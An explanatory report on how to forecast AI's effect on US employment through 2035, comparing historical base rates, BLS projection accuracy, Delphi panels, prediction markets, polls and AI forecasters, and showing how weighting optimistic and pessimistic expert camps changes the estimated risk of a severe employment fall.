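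Dario Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That would be at least as fast as the decline in photographic process workers, which was a small occupation. Entry-level white-collar workers number in the millions, and no group of that size in the table has shrunk nearly as fast. But entry-level jobs can disappear faster than whole occupations, because if firms stop hiring juniors, the existing ones gain experience and leave the category without anyone being laid off.

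The rates also depend on when one starts counting. Otis developed a self-service elevator in the 1920s, but the number of US elevator operators kept rising until 1950, when it reached 114,473. It then fell to almost zero by 1990. Measuring from 1950 therefore gives a faster decline than measuring from the invention. A forecaster in 2026 doesn't know how far an occupation exposed to AI is through a similar rise and fall.

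Even when an occupation shrinks quickly, its workers may not suffer much. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) found in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* that Swedish workers whose occupations declined lost on average no more than 2 to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013. Many moved to other work, although some spent longer unemployed or in retraining.

### How much the mix of jobs changes in a decade

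A state agency setting aside money for unemployment benefits is concerned with all occupations together, so a reference class of whole decades may suit it better. Deming and colleagues measure "churn", the sum of the absolute changes in each occupational group's share of employment over a decade. Between 2012 and 2022, sales fell from 10.8% of jobs to 9.1%, which adds 1.7 points, and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Every shift counts twice, once where the share falls and once where it rises, so churn of 20 points means that 10% of jobs moved between groups.

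By this measure, the US labor market changed most between 1940 and 1970, as farming shrank, road transport replaced railroad work and clerical work expanded. It changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since 1880. Atkinson and Wu used finer categories and a slightly different formula, and estimated churn at 46% in the 1960s and 18% in the 2000s. Both studies rely on census data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if their sources were independent. Atkinson and Wu's series back to 1850 also fits modern jobs into the categories of 1950, which hides some recent change.

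Atkinson and Wu also counted jobs lost in occupations that shrank. These losses averaged 5.9% of all jobs per decade in the twentieth century, peaking at almost 9% in the 1940s, and fell to 4.1% in the 2000s. The two judged that technology had directly eliminated more jobs than it created in every decade since 1850. The economy still added jobs because cheaper goods and higher wages left people with more to spend, mostly on things that existing occupations produced.

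Unemployment fell during the decade with 46% churn, from 5.5% in 1960 to 3.5% in 1969. So even a forecaster who expects AI to double the recent pace of occupational change would have no historical reason to expect mass unemployment.

### Total employment under earlier technologies

Steam, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning they found uses across the whole economy and kept improving. Total employment in the United States grew while Americans adopted them. It rose from about 27 million in 1900 to about 48 million in 1929, by which time electric motors ran most factories. Between 1980 and 2000, as computers spread through offices, it rose from 99 million to 137 million.

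Population growth explains most of these increases, so the employed share of adults is a better measure. The table uses the official annual averages.

| Decade | Employed share at start | Employed share at end | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 56.1% | 56.1% | 0% |
| 1960–1970 | 56.1% | 57.4% | +2.3% |
| 1970–1980 | 57.4% | 59.2% | +3.1% |
| 1980–1990 | 59.2% | 62.8% | +6.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 62.8% | 64.4% | +2.5% |
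| 2000–2010 | 64.4% | 58.5% | −9.2% |
| 2010–2020 | 58.5% | 56.8% | −2.9% |

The median change over a decade was a 2.3% rise, but that is a poor starting point for the 2030s. Much of the growth before 2000 came from women taking paid work, which can't happen again on the same scale, and the population is now aging. The economists' forecast of a 3.6% fall by 2030 is within the range of past decades.

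The low end of Amodei's forecast, a fall of 6.3%, is also within the reference class. Between 2007 and 2010, the employed share fell by 7.1%, from 63.0% to 58.5%. A financial crisis caused most of that drop, so it shows that employment can fall this far in a few years but not that technology can cause such a fall. The high end of Amodei's forecast, a fall of 16.7%, is far outside the class.

### One occupation, five answers

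If an occupation has a million jobs in 2025 and AI can do much of its work, the forecast for 2035 depends on which past cases the occupation resembles.

| Reference class | Jobs in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Photographic process workers | 250,000 |
| Telephone operators | 570,000 |
| Office and administrative support, if total employment stays level | 780,000 |
| The 27 occupations in Michael Handel's study that people had cited as at risk, 2008–2018 | 1,075,000 |
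| All occupations, 2014–2024 | 1,129,000 |

The classes in the top three rows contain only occupations that shrank, and a forecaster can pick them only in hindsight. The 27 occupations in Handel's study are a fairer comparison because people had named them as vulnerable before anyone knew the outcome, and they still grew. According to Anthropic, an earlier, well-known attempt to identify jobs that might move abroad flagged about a quarter of US jobs, and most of those were also still growing healthily a decade later.

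Many past warnings concerned immature technology. Translators, for example, were on Handel's list years before machines could translate well. Someone who thinks that today's AI can do the work has a reason to move away from a starting point based on those warnings.

A forecaster can make that adjustment with Bayes' rule instead of choosing one row. In Handel's data, about 15% of occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Suppose that hiring of young workers drops sharply in 60% of occupations about to shrink that fast and in 20% of the others. These two figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Because the drop is three times as likely in an occupation heading for a steep decline, seeing it raises the odds of that decline from 15:85 to 45:85, a probability of about 35%. The evidence would have to be much stronger than this to turn a 15% chance into a near certainty.

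Differences in demand are another reason to prefer one class over another. Farms and factories lost workers partly because people wanted only so much more food and goods as prices fell. Deming and colleagues expect education and health care to be different, because richer people want to learn more and live longer. On that reasoning, farming would be a better guide to the future of routine bookkeeping than to nursing's.

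### How accurate the official projections have been

BLS already combines many of these considerations in its ten-year projections. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) describes the method. BLS first projects population, GDP and labor force participation, then the demand for each industry's output and the workers needed to produce it. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations. Flight attendants, for example, made up 25.8% of workers in scheduled air transportation in 2019.

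BLS assumes full employment in the target year, so its projection of 3.1% more jobs by 2034 isn't evidence against mass unemployment. One can, however, test how well BLS predicts which occupations will grow.

Atalay compared BLS projections with actual changes in the employment shares of about 100 occupational groups. The projections explained 16.3% of the variation in 2000–2010 and 25.6% in 2010–2019. Adding Frey and Osborne's automation scores raised the second figure to 33.9%, so their ranking contained some information that BLS had missed. One of the worst errors was for telemarketers. BLS had expected their number to grow by 7% in the 2010s, but it fell by almost half.

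In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, Heppner (2024) found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has understated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. BLS also expected retail sales employment to hold steady, but it fell.

That seems to conflict with another of Atalay's results. When BLS projected that one group's share would grow by 10 points more than another's, the actual difference averaged about 11 points in 2010–2019 and 9 points in 2000–2010, which suggests that the projections were not too timid. Both findings can be true. Dividing that slope by the correlation shows how much more widely the actual changes varied than the projected ones:

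- 2000–2010: 0.937/√0.163 = 2.3
- 2010–2019: 1.079/√0.256 = 2.1

Actual changes were a little over twice as large as projected ones, close to Heppner's estimate, because the projections left out everything BLS could not foresee. Even a very good forecaster's central estimates vary less than the outcomes, so it is a mistake to read them as the full extent of likely change.

Heppner recommends that BLS publish ranges, and Atalay's regression suggests how wide they should be. Its standard errors imply a typical miss of about 15 percentage points. If the misses follow a bell curve, a group that BLS expects to keep its share has about a one in ten chance of losing at least a fifth of that share within nine years.

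*How predictable is job destruction?* (2025), by Maxim Massenkoff, an economist now at Anthropic, compares the outlooks in the government's career handbook from the 1940s to the 1990s with later employment. According to The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), employment grew by 57% over the next two decades in the third of jobs with the best outlooks and by 12% in the third with the worst. Total employment usually grew by more than a third over 20 years, so the bottom third's share of employment fell even though it gained jobs.

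Most of this accuracy came from continuing existing trends. Massenkoff found that the handbook was only slightly more accurate than simple extrapolation, and according to Anthropic's summary of his work, it added little. Old trends also misled the handbook's writers about technology. In the 1940s, they expected the number of telegraph operators to fall too gradually to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs.

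BLS also evaluates its own projections. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–2024 reports that the agency correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82% of the time. A BLS economist interviewed on The Indicator gave a figure of almost 70%, presumably for a different period or set of occupations. BLS projected average growth of 6.5%, but actual growth was 12.9%, partly because of the recovery from the 2008 recession.

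A harder test compares BLS projections with a rule that every occupation will keep its current share of jobs. The table shows the sum of the errors in the shares, in percentage points.

| | BLS | No change in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 22 major groups | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 |

BLS's errors were 17% smaller for the major groups but only 7% smaller for detailed occupations. Office and administrative support fits the pattern Heppner describes. Its share of jobs fell by 2.07 percentage points, and BLS's projection was off by 1.44 points, so BLS foresaw less than a third of the decline.

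The errors of the no-change rule also equal the decade's churn as Deming and colleagues define it. The churn of 21.1 points for detailed occupations is close to Atkinson and Wu's 18% for the 2000s and less than half their 46% for the 1960s. The comparison is rough because the categories differ, but the decade that included the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT was not exceptional.

### The case that AI has no reference class

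Earlier machines took over some kinds of work and left others to people. Farm workers could move to factories, and factory workers' children could move to offices, because tractors couldn't assemble cars and assembly lines couldn't write reports. If AI can do most cognitive work, it would also compete for the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. The growth of total employment under steam and electricity would then be a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, because that growth depended on people moving into work that machines couldn't do.

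People who hold this view sometimes propose horses as a better class, a comparison the economist Wassily Leontief made in the early 1980s. People kept finding new work for horses through most of the industrial revolution, and the number of horses and mules in the United States reached about 26 million around 1915. Then engines became better at almost everything horses did, and by 1960 only about 3 million remained, a decline of about 4.7% a year. But human workers, unlike horses, can learn new trades and buy what machines produce.

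Trend-following has also done badly at forecasting AI. Superforecasters, who rely heavily on base rates, were among the furthest off in Benjamin Todd's scoring. A forecaster who expects AI to follow the usual course of a new technology may be repeating their mistake.

Finally, very few cases exist. Steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers all spread without causing lasting mass unemployment, if one blames the 1930s on the financial collapse. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that something will happen next time when it has happened *s* times in *n* past cases:

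(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) = (0 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 17%

Someone who blames the 1930s on machines would count one failure in four cases and get 33%. So four successes are weak evidence that the fifth technology will be safe, even before considering how AI differs from the earlier ones.

### What adoption lags can answer

The best reply is that major technologies have spread slowly. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3% of US homes had electric lighting in 1899, and only half of factory capacity ran on electricity in the early 1920s. Steam-driven factories had clustered their machines around a central driveshaft, so owners had to redesign the buildings to get much benefit from electric motors. Farmers were equally slow to replace hand threshing with steam engines, which had existed since the early 1800s. Deming and colleagues expect AI to affect the labor market as much as these technologies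 did, but over decades.

BLS similarly assumes that technological change will be gradual. It says this assumption has generally worked well, partly because employers take time to fit new tools into their business, but it acknowledges that AI might speed up the change. It adjusts its projections for new technology only when the evidence is convincing. This keeps it from reacting to short-lived trends, but it also means its projections will be late to reflect a sharp break from past patterns.

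Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show the lag. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic's measure of actual use, which gives more weight to automation, covered only 33%. The measure counts only use of Anthropic's models, so total use of AI must be higher.

The payroll data so far also fit a slow decline. The 11% fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among the youngest workers in exposed occupations comes to 3.2% a year, which is a little faster than the decline of farming and a quarter of the rate for photographic process workers.

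The state's decision about its $1 million credit line depends heavily on the lag. Suppose the 17% is the chance that AI will cause mass unemployment while it spreads, with the risk equal in every year. If AI takes 40 years to spread, the chance over the next five years is about 2%, which is too low to make the credit line worth buying. If AI takes ten years, the chance is about 8%, which is high enough. A forecaster who accepts the whole history of occupations still has to estimate how fast AI will spread.

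Two things suggest that AI will spread faster than electricity did. Firms can use it on computers they already own without rebuilding anything, though they do have to reorganize work. Customers can also adopt it without waiting for firms. Photographic process workers and travel agents lost their jobs quickly because people began to print or share their own pictures and book their own flights. Workers who sell advice directly to the public, such as tax preparers, could lose jobs in the same way. AI that has to fit into a hospital's procedures will probably spread more slowly.

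Deming and colleagues also see early signs that change is speeding up. The share of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5% in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, and retail sales lost 850,000 workers in a decade when the economy added more than 19 million jobs. They can't tell whether the faster change since 2020 is an early effect of AI or a temporary one of the pandemic.

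### When the forecasters have already seen the chart

Many expert forecasts already draw on a reference class. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues cited historical base rates as one reason for staying near the trend. Even the outcomes they forecast under rapid AI progress have precedents, with GDP growth similar to that after the Second World War and labor force participation similar to that before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

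Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the historical data shown in the survey may also have pulled answers toward the trend. Kahneman and Tversky would probably have welcomed some of this pull, since people usually give base rates too little weight. But nobody knows how strong it was, which makes it harder to combine the survey with the historical record.

Suppose an economist expects participation of 54%, then sees a historical chart that suggests 62%, and answers 58%. A planner then averages that answer with the historical 62% and gets 60%. The planner meant to give history half the weight but has given it three-quarters.

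Organizers could measure how much the charts influence forecasts by showing the charts to a randomly chosen half of the panel. They could also ask everyone for a forecast before and after seeing the charts, and publish both.

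## How do the methods compare on the same question?

Researchers have given groups using different forecasting methods the same questions about known facts or events a few months away. The differences in accuracy were mostly small. For US employment in 2035, the method matters less than the weight given to the high-displacement camp.

### Small groups and almanac questions

In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) divided 227 students into 44 groups, most of four to six people, with eleven groups using each method. Some held ordinary meetings, some answered a two-round Delphi questionnaire by computer, and some traded in a play-money market. The rest were "nominal groups", whose members wrote down answers alone, discussed them and then answered alone again. Every group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans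 aged 65 and over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Meetings | 7.21 |

The overall differences between the methods could easily be due to chance. Only Delphi did significantly better than a plain average of the group's own first answers. The markets did significantly worse than the meetings on three questions and never significantly better. That surprised the eight researchers Graefe and Armstrong had asked for predictions, most of whom had experience with markets. They had predicted that markets would come second.

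The experiment put markets at a disadvantage, since the few traders had no way to explain their bets to one another. It is still relevant to AI and jobs because many contracts on that topic also trade very little. The students found trading the most difficult method and had the most confidence in the Delphi results.

### Markets against scored polls

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared prediction markets with scored polls, the usual format of a forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a play-money market, submit probabilities alone, or submit them as part of a team. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

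Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the average for being too cautious or too confident. *Research summary prediction polling* adds that the comparison was uneven, because only the poll teams could collaborate and the traders had no real money at stake.

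*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) added the tournament's best forecasters, the top 2% from earlier seasons. The table gives average Brier scores on 136 questions. This version of the score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Top forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 |

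Using top forecasters reduced the error by about 21%, although there were only a third as many of them. The gap between polls and markets was about a third of that size and could be due to chance. A plain average of the top forecasters' answers beat the elaborate formula applied to everyone else's by 15%. Many of the top forecasters had chosen their own format, so the comparison between polls and markets is less reliable for them than for the others.

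In a separate test on 147 questions, markets with an automated trader were more accurate than ordinary ones, particularly when few people traded. This supports paying for automated traders on occupation contracts. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people trade and state their probabilities. Combining prices with the stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone, so an exchange running markets on AI and jobs could improve its forecasts by also asking traders for their probabilities.

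### Contests with AI forecasters

AI systems have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

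Several AI systems match superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison has become less reliable.

Markets remain hard to beat. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from markets and other forecasting sites, and forecasters usually see the current price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than those prices and forecasts. The two that came closest to clearly beating them were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) likewise found that an average of several language models had about twice the market's Brier score, where lower is better. An earlier study found such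 an average as good as a human crowd, but the people in that crowd forecast only once, while traders keep updating.

AI systems could cheaply forecast every occupation every month. But combining more systems does not necessarily improve the forecast, since a team of all 274 systems in Wilson's contest finished 12 points behind the professionals. AI systems are also hard to test on past employment, because they may have already read the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to distrust tests on questions that have already resolved. Nobody has yet scored an AI forecast made nine years ahead.

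### From 82 days to nine years

The median question in Atanasov and colleagues' tournament was open for 82 days. A question asked now about employment in 2035 would be open about 40 times as long, until early 2036.

Top forecasters' advantage probably carries over in part to forecasts about AI and jobs, because it persisted from year to year and in both formats. But according to *Research summary prediction polling*, researchers attributed about half of the gains from training, teamwork and selecting top forecasters to a reduction in random error. The camps disagree for reasons they can state, so reducing random error would not resolve this.

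Team polls had their biggest advantage over markets at the start of long-running questions, which suggests that polls suit distant events better. But those questions lasted only months. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems in which markets and Delphi did equally well. None of these experiments was designed to show what happens to the forecasts of a minority with a different theory of the economy, which is the main difficulty in forecasting for 2035.

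### The four methods side by side

Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) recommended Delphi as relatively simple, cheap and suitable for nearly any forecasting problem. The other methods have extra requirements, such as test questions, traders or long data series.

| Method | What it needs | Effect on a dissenting minority | How soon one can check it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Experts willing to answer several times | Pulls it toward the median | Not until the forecast falls due | Agreement without learning |
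| Performance weighting | At least ten seed questions close to the real one | Amplifies or removes it, depending on a few test answers | Test answers at once, the forecast when due | Weights that reflect luck or the wrong skill |
| Prediction market or tournament | Published data, many participants and a reason to take part | A price can reflect it if the minority bets, but a median can hide it | Short-term questions within a year or two | Thin trading and little research on distant events |
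| Historical record | Long data series and a suitable reference class | Ignores it unless the class includes similar cases | At once, on past decades | Missing a change without precedent |

### One question, several answers

The question is how many people will have jobs in the United States in 2035, compared with 2025. Only Metaculus forecasts exactly this, so the other figures need some conversion.

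**Official projection.** BLS projects 3.1% growth for 2024–2034. Moving the period forward a year at the same pace leaves the figure unchanged.

**Expert panel.** Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts for 2030 and 2050 only. A straight line between the economists' medians gives a participation rate of 60.3% in 2035, and unemployment is 5% in both years. The employed share of adults would be 0.603 × 0.95 = 57.3%, compared with 60.1% in 2025. If the adult population grows by 5% over the decade, which is an assumption, total employment hardly changes:

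0.573/0.601 × 1.05 = 1.001

For rapid AI progress, the economists forecast a labor force participation rate of 55% in 2050. A straight line from the January 2025 rate to that forecast gives 59.6% in 2035. With their forecast of 6% unemployment, employment in 2035 would be about 2% lower than in 2025. Each extra percentage point of population growth would add about one point to the change in employment.

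**Historical record.** The employed share fell by 2.9% between 2010 and 2020, when the large postwar generation had begun to retire. If that happened again, total employment would be 2% higher in 2035. Repeating the worst decade since 1950, the 2000s, would lower total employment by 5%, and repeating the best would raise it by 11%.

Dario Amodei's high-displacement forecast was for 10–20% unemployment by 2030 at the latest. If that lasted until 2035, with labor force participation at the economists' 60.3%, employment would be 5% to 16% lower than in 2025.

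| Source | Change in US employment, 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| BLS projection | +3.1% |
| Historical record, repeating 2010–2020 | +2% |
| Economists' medians | About 0% |
| Economists' medians, if AI progress is rapid | −2% |
| Metaculus median | −2.2% |
| One of Metaculus's paid forecasters | −11% |
| Amodei, if his range lasts until 2035 | −5% to −16% |
| Delphi panel | No figure |
| Experts weighted by tested accuracy | No figure |
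| Prediction market | No figure |

Nobody appears to have run a Delphi panel or a performance-weighted survey on this question, and no prediction market appears to cover it. Kalshi's unemployment contracts don't help because they concern the peak rate before 2030, which can't be converted into employment in 2035.

The first five figures lie within about five points of one another, or roughly 8 million jobs. The middle 50% of the Metaculus forecast spans 16 points, so the choice among these methods matters less than the uncertainty within one of them. But all five are central estimates, and a planner mainly needs to know the chance of a severe fall.

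### How the weight on each camp changes the risk

A severe fall here means that employment in 2035 is at least 10% below its 2025 level, or about 16 million fewer jobs. Total US employment grew in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, so the historical record contains no such fall. The Metaculus percentiles imply about a 27% chance of one.

Suppose the low-displacement camp gives a severe fall a 1% chance and the high-displacement camp gives it 60%. The first column of results below shows the average of their probabilities, a method that suits camps with different theories. The other two columns change one camp's answer. All the inputs are invented.

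| Weight on the high-displacement camp | Camps say 1% and 60% | Camps say 5% and 60% | Camps say 1% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% | 13% | 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 31% | 33% | 16% |

In the first column, each additional 10 points of weight on the high-displacement camp adds about six points of risk. The camp would need a weight of about 44% to reach the 27% on Metaculus. This does not mean that 44% of the people on Metaculus belong to that camp, since moderate forecasters may also give a severe fall a substantial chance.

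When the high-displacement camp has little weight, the combined risk depends heavily on the other camp's answer. If the high-displacement camp has a weight of 5%, raising the low-displacement camp's answer from 1% to 5% doubles the combined risk. Organizers should therefore question the majority about its certainty as carefully as they question the minority about its alarm. An economist who expects stable employment but gives a wide range for the rapid scenario may find 1% hard to defend.

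### Who could justify a weight

The number of experts in each camp is a poor basis for weighting their forecasts, because that number depends on who took part. Past accuracy would be a better basis, but the questions resolved so far have not tested the camps' views on jobs.

Top forecasters could instead act as judges, reading both camps' arguments and estimating the chance that each is right. They have some record in economics. Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 central bank meetings, and the superforecasters had the better Brier score, 0.102 to 0.126. But Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, and interest rate decisions are much closer and more familiar than mass displacement. The judges would also disagree, since the superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' survey were split over what rapid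 AI progress would do to labor force participation.

Nobody can currently justify a precise weight, but people outside both camps with good forecasting records could justify a range. They should write down their weights and reasons before seeing one another's answers. If they choose weights from 5% to 30%, the illustrative risk runs from 4% to 19%, and the official who has to act can see how much of the decision still depends on judgment. Neither AI companies nor their critics should set the weights alone, because both have a stake in the answer.

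### Reporting a split to a decision-maker

An official needs the combined chance, each camp's own forecast and the weight at which the decision would change. Suppose the state's $1 million credit line is worth buying if the chance of a severe fall is above 5%. With the camps at 1% and 60%, the high-displacement camp then needs a weight of about 7%, because (5 − 1)/(60 − 1) = 0.068. A note to the state's budget office, using the invented inputs, could read:

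Most forecasts put US employment in 2035 between 2% below and 3% above its 2025 level. A minority of forecasters expect a fall of 5% to 16%. If the minority has a one in five chance of being right, the chance of a fall of 10% or more is 13%. The credit line is worth buying if the minority has at least a 7% chance of being right. The forecasting office will review these figures in mid-2028.

The note should also explain what a percentage means. Graefe and Armstrong recall that in 2008 a financial journalist took a market price implying an 80% chance of a US bank bailout to mean that 80% of the traders expected one. A reader could similarly mistake the 13% for the share of experts who expect a collapse.

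### Which near-term questions would move the weights

When a near-term question resolves, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the high-displacement camp is right by the probability that camp gave the outcome, divided by the probability the other camp gave it.

The table starts from a weight of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The camps' answers are invented, but their averages for the second and third questions roughly match the odds on Metaculus.

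| Question | High camp | Low camp | Weight if yes | Weight if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-2028, have experienced workers in the most exposed occupations lost ground as the youngest have? | 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |
| Is unemployment among new graduates above 10% in 2027? | 50% | 20% | 38% | 14% |
| Is total employment lower in 2027 than in 2025? | 65% | 45% | 27% | 14% |

The answer to the question about experienced workers would change the forecast the most. A "yes" would raise the illustrative chance of a severe fall from 13% to 39%, and a "no" would lower it to 6%. The question also compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so a general recession would affect the answer less than it would affect total employment.

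Forecasters on the Metaculus hub disagree most, relative to the range of possible answers, about how much the mix of occupations will change between November 2022 and 2027. The median forecast is 8.7%, and the middle half runs from 7.1% to 12.3%. That question could be a good test, but some of the disagreement may be about how to measure the mix rather than how AI will change it.

Organizers should collect each camp's answers before the data arrive, so that neither can later claim to have expected the result. *Research summary prediction polling* describes "conditional trees", in which forecasters state how an early result would change their forecast of a later one. In practice, forecasts may move much less than in the table, as the 2024 adversarial collaboration on AI risk suggests.
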